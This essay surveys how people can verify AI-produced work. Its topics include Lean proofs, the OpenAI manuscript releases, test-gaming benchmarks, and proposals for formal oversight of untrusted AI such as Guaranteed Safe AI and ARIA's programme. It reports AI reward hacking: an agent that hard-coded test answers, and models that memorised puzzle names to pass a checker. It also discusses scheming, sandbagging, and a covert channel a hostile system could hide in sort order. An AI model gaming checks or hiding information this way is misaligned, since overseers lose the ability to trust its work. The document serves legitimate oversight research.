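The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the function is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part ½. The statement fits on one line, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1859.

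On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he published it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to check. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, and understanding it would take far longer.

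A day later, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the statement and the proof as correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that community members confirmed the statement by using two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the library's version of the hypothesis. Several checkers then accepted an exported copy of the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The extra checkers were a sensible precaution, since the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was only four months old.

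People therefore had to judge one line, and software could check the other 17 million. This is enough only if the goal is to find out whether the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians usually also want to know why. Hindustan Times reports in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this is not a proof, because a proof has to give people insight. The Lean file settles whether the hypothesis is true, but explaining the result remains an open-ended task.

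#### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model that had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many of the proofs have Lean versions, and that OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version may contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A proof checker would have rejected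 an argument that fails because of a wrong sign.

It is unclear how many of the manuscripts have this protection. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that 162 of them, or 22%, were verified in Lean. But Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes an OpenAI representative as saying that about half of the results had appeared without full verification, which suggests a much larger verified share. The figures may differ partly because the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, so a count of results need not match a count of manuscripts.

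Manuscripts without a Lean proof take a reader far more work to check than those with one. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes running all the released Lean proofs through a checker without understanding any of them. Each manuscript without a Lean proof needs an expert in its field. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) retells the mathematician Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who tried to read one about a problem that had long interested him, but found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a journal referee.

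A proof checker doesn't test whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it, so even a checked proof may fall short of what its publisher claims. Each of the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, came with a Lean certificate, and OpenAI originally said that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

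#### Programs that pass their tests

Verified code comes below theorems in the table because software specifications are longer and more often incomplete. Tests capture even less of what the software should do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests miss when coding agents build whole systems. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

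For each task, the agent received a description and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in a single query. The description stated that users would combine features, so the hidden tests added no new requirements.

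Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost every visible test, but many failed the hidden ones. The researchers subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap. For Claude Code, it was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on the method for choosing which drafts to develop further. Weaker models had larger gaps on average. The gap also tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although the fit was loose. More rounds of revision did not reliably reduce the gap.

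One agent that was supposed to write a compiler clearly gamed the tests by producing a 2,900-line program that recognised the test inputs and looked up the answers in a table. But an agent that makes an unintentional mistake in combining two features will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so using the gap between visible and hidden test scores to measure reward hacking includes ordinary bugs. The gap is better read as a measure of how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, which is a problem for a developer who relies on them whether the cause is gaming or a bug.

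#### Rules that only repeat the examples

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) isolated the gaming more cleanly with a set of logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model reads descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule that separates those going east from those going west. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. One good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The answer "train0 goes east" contains no general rule, but an automatic check that only compares predicted directions with the given ones would accept it.

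The researchers therefore renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties the same, and checked each model's answer again. The rule about red cars still works after this change, but an answer that mentions train0 does not. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the one with new names.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 produced four shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, so it apparently used some of the extra computation to find ways past the check. Most shortcuts were on the harder puzzles. In some shortcuts, the model made the list of names look like a general rule, which would make the shortcut harder for a person to notice.

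Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because models trained without it produced none. This comparison is weak on its own because OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models produced no shortcuts despite having such training. A controlled experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model identically, except that they rewarded one using the original check and the other using the renamed one. In the run rewarded by the original check, the scores from the two checks began to diverge after about 250 updates and were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale after 500, while in the other run they stayed close throughout.

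Renaming doesn't close every loophole. A rule that listed the exact combination of cars on each eastbound train would still pass. But the goal is precise enough that someone who notices a loophole can write a better check.

#### Research and advice

Some research aims to improve a number, such as the speed of a program or the accuracy of a model. Carlsmith calls such work "number-go-up" in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend). He distinguishes it from normal science, in which people also have to judge whether an experiment is interesting and whether a hypothesis fits the data. A metric can show that one model is more accurate than another on a given test, but not whether the test resembles real use or whether the proposed explanation is right.

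Suppose a company asks an agent whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics. The agent writes the code, runs the experiments and reports a higher score. Software can confirm that the code runs and that the score is correct. An expert might still reject the conclusion, perhaps because the agent gave the new method more computation than the old one, or because some test questions also appeared in the training data.

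The bottom row of the table is what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods can settle much and people have to rely on "just thinking about it". His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

Advice can also be hard to evaluate. Suppose an AI system advises a company to close a factory. The consequences may take years to appear and depend partly on luck, and nobody will see what would have happened if the factory had stayed open. If the system's developers train it on how satisfied its clients are in the first week, it may learn to give advice that sounds confident or agrees with what the client already wanted to do.

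### Is judging easier than doing?

If judging work were generally much easier than producing it, people could oversee AI systems that outperform them at that work, even without a formal checker. Researchers disagree about how often judging is that much easier.

The case for optimism is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but only a few seconds to confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Similarly, a diner can recognise a good meal without being able to cook it, and a referee can spot a flaw in an experiment he would never have thought of himself. Carlsmith thinks that people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science, and he is correspondingly hopeful about automating alignment research that depends on experiments.

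The judge can also set conditions for accepting work. Necula and Lee's operating system refused any foreign code that came without a proof, rather than trying to analyze the code itself. Similarly, the person who commissions a report can insist on seeing the data and reject any argument that is hard to follow. Comparing two answers is often easier than assessing one alone, and a judge who is unsure can always reject an answer.

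Critics can point out that 89 × 97 is an unusual case because a single multiplication settles it. For many goals, success means that something is absent. A cipher is secure if no practical attack can break it, so a judge would have to rule out every such attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Judging the cipher is therefore harder than hiding a weakness in it, which requires knowing only one attack that works. Similarly, when a long plan depends on one false assumption, its author may know where the weak point is, but the reader has to find it.

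Judges also need to know the field. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, and noted that without expert review it is hard to establish whether such arguments are correct. AI systems can produce manuscripts faster than experts can read them, just as they produce code faster than programmers can review it.

Both sides can be right about their own examples, so the important question is which examples resemble the work people will want AI systems to do. Even where judging an answer is easier than producing one, the judging may not be reliable enough. A judge who accepts only 1% of wrong answers is probably better at judging a hard task than almost anyone is at doing it, but if right answers are rare enough, most of the answers this judge accepts will be wrong. The same judge would be adequate for tasks that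 a system usually gets right.

#### Critique and debate

Confirming a specific flaw is often easier than finding it. Nobody can quickly confirm that a cipher is secure, for instance, but if someone supplies an attack, anyone can run it and see whether it works. AI-assisted critique tries to use this difference. One AI system produces an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and the human judge considers only the flaws that the critic reports.

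In the earlier example, the judge accepted 999 wrong answers along with the 100 right ones. If a critic exposed a real flaw in 90% of those wrong answers and never led the judge to reject a right one, about 100 wrong answers would remain, and half of the accepted answers would be right instead of 9%. That is a large improvement but still far short of a sound checker. If the critic finds nothing, the answer may be right or the critic may have missed a flaw. Training the first system against the critic also rewards it for producing flaws that the critic misses.

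A critic is more useful when it identifies a specific flaw than when it gives an overall opinion. 24tv.ua reports that Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's headline results, and the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Unless a mathematician can confirm a specific error, this is only one model's opinion of another's work.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each tries to expose the weaknesses in the other's case, and a person decides who won. The honest side is supposed to have the advantage because a false claim should be harder to defend than to refute. If one side claims that a 300-page report supports its answer, the other can challenge a single step in that argument, and the judge has to understand only that step. But the method fails if both systems miss the same flaw or if the judge can't follow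 the disputed step. The judge may also prefer the more persuasive speaker.

Carlsmith leaves open how far such techniques can go. He doubts, for example, that they would let average crowd workers evaluate new string theory research.

### Judging the process instead of the answer

When people can't judge a piece of work, they often look at who produced it and how. A patient usually can't assess an operation but can ask about the surgeon's training and record. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it, and notes that most real evaluation combines the two. Proof-carrying code relies only on evaluating the output, while a digital signature, the alternative Necula criticised, is evidence only about the process.

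For AI systems, Carlsmith considers two main sources of evidence about the process. Researchers can study a system's behaviour under many conditions, especially on tasks where they can check the answers well, or they can try to understand its internal workings. In both cases they want to predict how the system will behave on tasks where they can't check the answers.

Suppose a system completes 1,000 checked tasks without giving a dishonest answer. If it were dishonest on 0.3% of such tasks, the chance of a clean record would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Its true rate of dishonesty is therefore probably below 0.3%, provided the 1,000 tasks are a fair sample. This limit applies to tasks that nobody can check only if there is reason to expect the system to behave the same way on them.

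One reason it might not is what researchers call scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and deliberately deceives its overseers. A scheming system could behave perfectly whenever it expected to be checked. Carlsmith argues that if researchers could rule out scheming, studying a model's behaviour would be very informative even if they understood little about its internal workings.

#### Does anything carry over from checkable tasks?

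Testing whether a skill or habit has carried over to a new task is difficult because researchers need a trustworthy score on that task. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided the problem by using new tasks that were also checkable. Training on the exact reward improved the model's explanations of access-control programs it had not seen before. On 14 real access policies, the training caused no loss but no significant gain either.

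Padding carried over more clearly. The model that had learned to cite irrelevant features kept citing them on the real policies, although this did not show in its overall score. Shortcut-taking may also have carried over to the train puzzles. If OpenAI did not train its models on such puzzles, they must have learned to take shortcuts on other tasks.

In the experiment where Ma and colleagues rewarded both proofs and patches, the reward also included the projects' own tests, so the results don't show whether practice at proofs carried over to the patches. These experiments also don't show whether honesty on checkable tasks leads to honesty on open-ended ones. Researchers could test this more directly by training a system only on checkable tasks, then asking it questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't, to see whether it tries to mislead the judges. The result would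 still apply only to questions that somebody can already answer.

Carlsmith proposes using checkable work to make it easier to judge alignment research that is harder to check. AI systems would first automate the parts of alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. They could then run many experiments on critique, how behaviour carries over between tasks, and ways to detect scheming. Better methods would help people evaluate conceptual research.

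A scheming system might sabotage open-ended work, and Carlsmith thinks people would then need much stronger ways to evaluate its output. The system might also deliberately hold back good ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. A sound checker doesn't protect against this, because it only checks the answers the system submits.

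## Proposals to rely on proofs when the AI system is not trusted

Some researchers propose using proofs to guard against AI systems that may be working against their users. They expect AI systems to become very capable before anyone can tell whether their intentions are good, so they would accept only work that comes with a proof. A hostile system could still withhold good answers, but it could not get a bad one accepted if the proof covered everything that would make an answer bad.

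### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that share three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification according to the world model.

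A specification for sorting needs no world model because it only relates an input to an output. A specification that a robot never injures anyone is about what happens after the output, so it also requires a description of the robot, the room and the people in it.

The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. It can take this form, for example:

```
for every world model M under consideration:
    probability of a violation, according to M  ≤  δ
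```

Here δ is the risk that society is willing to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have people set it through collective deliberation. The limit has to hold for every model under consideration because the designers may not know which is right, or even how likely each is to be right.

The paper ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The table gives a weak and a strong version of each, with the paper's example of a self-driving car.

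| Component | Weak version | Strong version | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Scenarios with road layouts, weather and the behaviour of other road users |
| Safety specification | A rule in English that an AI system interprets | A formal statement of all the important safety properties | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller core for unexpected situations |
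| Verifier | A set of tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation | A proof for the modelled scenarios |

While the car is driving, monitors check whether the road still matches the modelled scenarios. If it doesn't, a simpler backup system takes over and has to satisfy only the core rules.

The paper's other examples range from translating C programs into Rust to an AI system that designs geoengineering measures and proves that they would stabilise the climate. Translation is close to what verification tools already do, while the climate example would require a trustworthy model of how the whole climate system responds to interventions that nobody has tried.

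#### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme first led by David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors. ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

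The programme has since changed course twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI systems. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its toolkit for modelling and verification.

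ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, now directed by Nora Ammann and due to end in late 2027, dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's updated thesis for the programme from May 2026, explains that the programme had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which events had proved false. It adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

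The cybersecurity projects follow a more familiar model, in which some teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties and a separate team attacks it. The award for each building team is £2.5–3.5 million, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice about the funding call. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, one of which was a manned helicopter.

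ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model the physical world, so they are not evidence that the original idea was wrong. But they leave the most ambitious part of that idea largely untested. One of the remaining physical projects deals with pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the supply process. It is now working with companies to build and test systems based on those models.

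### Scalable formal oversight

Max von Hippel, who co-founded a company that translates informal requirements into formal ones, advocates a less ambitious approach. Von Hippel's *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* credits Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono with the name "scalable formal oversight". The term covers any use of formal methods to control AI systems that might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their users don't share. The main method is to have the AI system prove properties of the code it delivers. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel gives the example of asking for a calculator app with a proof that it has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviours.

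Von Hippel contrasts this with training models to refuse harmful requests. The same request to break into a bank's computers could come from a thief or from an engineer the bank hired to test its security, and the thief can claim to be the engineer. A proof about a program avoids this problem because it does not depend on who asked for the program or why.

Advocates also point out that people would have much less to read, although Miranda (2026) warns in *Asking the Right Question* that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

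### Proof-carrying output

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to other kinds of answer. An authority publishes a rule, φ, that a program can evaluate. An answer y to an input x complies if φ(x, y) = 1, and the AI system must supply a proof that its answer complies. The paper has working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

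Suppose that a country charges 20% tax on income above 10,000. The rule would be:

```
φ(income, tax) = 1   exactly when   tax = 0.2 × (income − 10,000)
                     (for incomes of at least 10,000)
```

For an income of 50,000, the AI system would return 8,000 and a proof. The user would check the proof with an independent program and then, before acting on the answer, record a cryptographic commitment on a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The commitment is like a sealed envelope containing the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker. An auditor could open it later and confirm that nobody has replaced the contents.

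Avni and colleagues regard this record as their main contribution to security. The proof itself adds little in the tax example, because anyone who can evaluate the rule can work out in one line whether 8,000 is right. A proof would be more useful if checking it took much less work than evaluating the rule.

The proposal does not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the rule. A taxpayer who submitted a false income statement would therefore get a valid proof of the wrong tax, as would all taxpayers if the authority had mistranslated the law into the rule.

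### The argument that the proposals share

These proposals all rely on much the same argument:

1. People can state formally a property that the work must have.
2. The checker accepts only work that has this property.
3. People use only work that the checker has accepted.
4. Any work that has the property is safe to use.

It follows that everything people use is safe. The argument is valid, and its main attraction is that it does not depend on the AI system's motives. Its premises are much more plausible for some kinds of work than for others.

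| Premise | Cryptographic library | Web application | Agent acting in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can state the property | Mostly, because published standards exist | For some parts, such as who may see which data | For simple limits, but broader properties need a world model |
| The checker is sound | Yes, if the trusted base is | Yes, but the trusted base is larger | At best, relative to the world model |
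| People use only checked work | Feasible | Hard, because applications include a lot of outside code | Only if something checks every action in time |
| The property is enough for safety | Nearly, for the library's own job | No, because much of what matters is not in the specification | Rarely |

A cryptographic library comes closest to satisfying all four premises, but CryptoProver's proofs give no guarantee to someone whose device uses one of the faster versions of Signal's Rust library. Even a library that works perfectly can't protect the keys if the app using it sends them to a third party.

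For a web application such as an online shop, a useful property would be:

```
for every request from a customer u:
    every order shown in the response belongs to u
```

A proof of this property would rule out a common and serious kind of privacy failure, if the login system identifies customers correctly. But a shop could satisfy the property and still charge the wrong price or make it nearly impossible to cancel a subscription. The shop's owner still has to rely on tests, reviews and some trust in the code's author for everything the proof doesn't cover.

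For an agent that handles a company's purchases and email, a daily spending limit is easy to state, and software can check each payment against it. The limit would stop the agent from emptying the company's bank account, but not from sending its largest customer an insulting email. "Never harm the company" would cover both, but nobody knows how to state it formally.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

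Andrew Dickson thinks the premises of these proposals fail for most serious threats from AI. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules.

One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but the verification did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

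Another example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone, we would have to simulate the virus and the whole human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We would also need to know the body's starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what such proofs would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

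A reader replied under Dickson's article that it attacks a straw man, because the proposals address narrower questions about DNA. The reader is partly right, since Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could enforce a fixed list of forbidden sequences by comparing text, without simulating a body. This is feasible because it leaves out the hardest cases, such as a new pathogen not on the list. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that system.

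#### Probabilities and cautious models

Dickson also criticises advocates for promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach does not need this, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for including doubts about the world model. Suppose that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and that a plan provably satisfies its specification for n steps according to the model. The probability that the plan satisfies it in reality is then at least

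```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If ε is 0.1%, this is 99% for a plan of ten steps but only 37% for a plan of 1,000. The system should therefore act for short periods and get a new proof before continuing.

The formula is correct, but we have to estimate ε from experience because no proof gives its value. Experience with today's conditions may be a poor guide once AI systems have changed them. Dickson is therefore right that the result is partly an estimate, even if the reasoning from ε onwards is exact.

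People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what someone will do. For example, if we assume that a pedestrian moves at no more than 3 metres per second, after two seconds he will be within 6 metres of where he started. A car that provably stays outside that circle cannot hit him during those two seconds, whichever way he goes. But a car that allows for every move that everyone nearby might make may hardly be able to move.

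This works because people can physically move only so fast. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how people respond to a persuasive message. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asks how anyone could model human psychology this way or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. This matters because an AI system that talks to people can do a lot of harm through them.

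#### Two general replies

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because the AI system, like someone attacking a cipher, needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to rule out every such plan. The AI system's knowledge of the world might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

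Their other reply is more convincing. Every method of making AI safe, including ordinary testing, relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least states them openly, so others can challenge them. For example, a company that tests its car for a million miles assumes that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the tests. A regulator can argue with that assumption more easily if it is written down. This makes formal modelling a better way to organise evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence will ever be strong enough to justify the word "guaranteed".

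#### Whether the proof describes this machine

Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser, the buyer would still have to check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, because it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to reduce this need with hardware that detects tampering and erases the secret keys used to authenticate it. Ammann lists the problem of matching the machine to the proof among the programme's open challenges.

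Software has the same problem in a milder form. Someone who runs a program on their own computer can compare its digital fingerprint with the one in the proof, but a person using an online chatbot cannot see which program is answering.

### Harm that the proof does not cover

Von Hippel concedes that code can satisfy every property its users thought to specify and still be dangerous in some other way. Kamran and colleagues give a small example from September 2023, when GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, completed a function meant to load a user's public encryption key. The completed function instead loaded the private key, which the user must keep secret. A proof that the function never accesses files outside the user's own directory would still have been valid, because both keys are in that directory.

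A hostile AI system could choose, from all the programs that satisfy a specification, the one that best serves its own purposes. Suppose a specification for sorting students by grade does not say how to order students with equal grades. Twenty students with the same grade can be listed in 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, so the program could use their order to leak 61 bits of secret information, about as much as an eight-character password, while still sorting every list correctly. A specification that allows only one order would close this channel, but others might remain, such as the program's running time.

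The proof also does not limit what people do with correct work. Von Hippel notes that it would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, because the information itself is harmful. It also would not stop companies from using reliable software for profitable but dangerous purposes, such as gambling on the outcome of military operations.

Advocates mostly accept these limits. Von Hippel argues that formal oversight solves some safety problems for which he knows no better solution, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend combining it with testing and other safeguards. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. The two sides therefore agree more about verified software than the debate suggests. They disagree mainly about whether the same method can ever cover AI systems that act freely in the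 world.

### The lack of tools for writing specifications

Von Hippel considers specification the most urgent technical problem. Formal specifications are very hard to write, even for experts, and they keep changing as a project develops. He doubts that scalable formal oversight is workable without much better tools, and says nobody has come close to providing them.

One way to reduce the work is to reuse a single specification across many programs. In the system that Kamran and colleagues propose, the user chooses a general safety property from a list, such as that the program may open only text files. Software then adds the necessary preconditions to every function that could violate the property, and the AI system must prove that these preconditions hold whenever it calls one of those functions. The user never writes formal logic, and a company could set the same property for all its programmers.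 This approach suits general prohibitions but cannot describe what a particular program is meant to do.

ARIA is funding tools that help people write and check specifications because, as Ammann writes, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions as AI systems do more of the proof work.

A reader of von Hippel's proposal objected that better tools would only move the problem, because someone must still judge whether the specification is right, and von Hippel agreed. Moving the problem can still be worthwhile if the specification is short, but less so if it runs to thousands of lines, as it did for Signal's library.

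### Does better verification also make AI systems more capable?

Another reader asked von Hippel whether his research could backfire by making potentially misaligned agents better at programming. He shares the concern, but he expects AI systems to surpass people at software engineering within about two years whatever he does. He therefore wants to make sure they are also good at formal proofs, so that people have some means of control. He admits he could be disastrously wrong.

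ARIA openly intends its work to improve AI systems. It will release its toolkit so that leading AI companies can use it to train their models in formal reasoning. Dalrymple calls this a win for both sides, because more skilful models would make the tools more useful.

How much harm this could do depends partly on whether skill at proofs makes a model better at other things, which Ma and colleagues' experiment with proofs and patches did not settle. It also depends on whether companies would develop these skills anyway. ARIA expected that they would, and cancelled its own machine-learning work for that reason. If ARIA is right, publishing the tools speeds up dangerous capabilities only a little, but it also does less to bring about the benefits.

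### Proofs about the neural network itself

A proof about one program written by an AI system establishes nothing about the next program the system writes. A proof about the neural network that produces the programs could in principle cover all its future outputs. Such a proof would be far more valuable, but also far harder to obtain.

Much of the difficulty in verifying a neural network is that nobody designs its internals to be easy to verify. Steve Omohundro, who has written a similar proposal with Max Tegmark, argues in a reply to Dickson that engineers only need to verify programs they have designed for the purpose. He is answering the common criticism that no method can verify every possible program. His answer also weakens an objection by Young, who reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of the problem of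 having AI systems verify the meaning of their own outputs are NP-complete. This implies that no fast method is likely to work in every case, but people can choose easier cases. A programmer can divide a program into small functions, each with its own contract and loop invariants, whereas training produces a large collection of numbers with no such divisions.

Some neural networks are made of simple units that each output the larger of their input and 0. Once we know which units output 0, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition. But in a network with 100 units, there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of which units output 0 and which don't, and a verifier may have to rule out a great many of them. Large language models have far more than 100 units.

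A verifier can save work by tracking a range of possible values for each unit instead of exact values. Suppose two units both output x, where x is between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges can prove only that it is between −1 and 1. That bound is sound but may be too loose to prove anything useful, and the bounds can get looser with each layer.

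A specification is often missing as well. Nobody can define in terms of pixels exactly which images contain a pedestrian, so there is no theorem to prove about whether a network recognises pedestrians correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead, for example by requiring that the car does not hit anyone. That requirement has a clear meaning, but the proof has to allow for the network's mistakes.

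#### Certificates for neural controllers

More progress is possible when a network controls a physical system with a clear goal, such as keeping a power grid stable. Ammann expects that a direct proof may often be out of reach, and suggests having an AI system find a certificate that is much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state x of the system:

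```
V(target) = 0,   and V(x) > 0 for every other state x
V(next state after x) < V(x)   for every x other than the target
```

Under some technical conditions, the system must then settle at its target. V plays much the same role as n − i in the argument that the maximum function's loop stops. For example, if a thermostat halves the difference x between the actual and desired temperatures at each step, we can use V(x) = x², because (x/2)² = x²/4 is smaller than x² unless x is 0.

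For a complicated controller, nobody may be able to write down a suitable V, but a second neural network can learn one. The inequality has to hold in every possible state, so testing a million states is not enough, and a verifier must still prove a statement about neural networks. That statement covers only one step at a time, which makes it much easier to prove than a statement about the system's behaviour over unlimited time. Like any proof about the physical world, the proof also depends on an accurate description of how the grid or the room responds.

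#### Replacing the network with a program

Another option is to turn what the network has learned into ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and produced a Python program that used the same algorithm. Dafny then verified that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly, not only those in the training data.

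The proof covers the extracted program, so the guarantee applies only if people run that program instead of the network. Addition is also an unusually favourable case because it has a short algorithm and an exact specification. No one has extracted a comparable program for a large language model's ability to hold a conversation or plan a project.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that modeling a network's surroundings may often be easier than understanding the network. They compare this with chess, whose rules are much simpler than any program that plays it well. A checker that tests each move against the rules can reject every illegal move, even if nobody can explain how the player chooses its moves.
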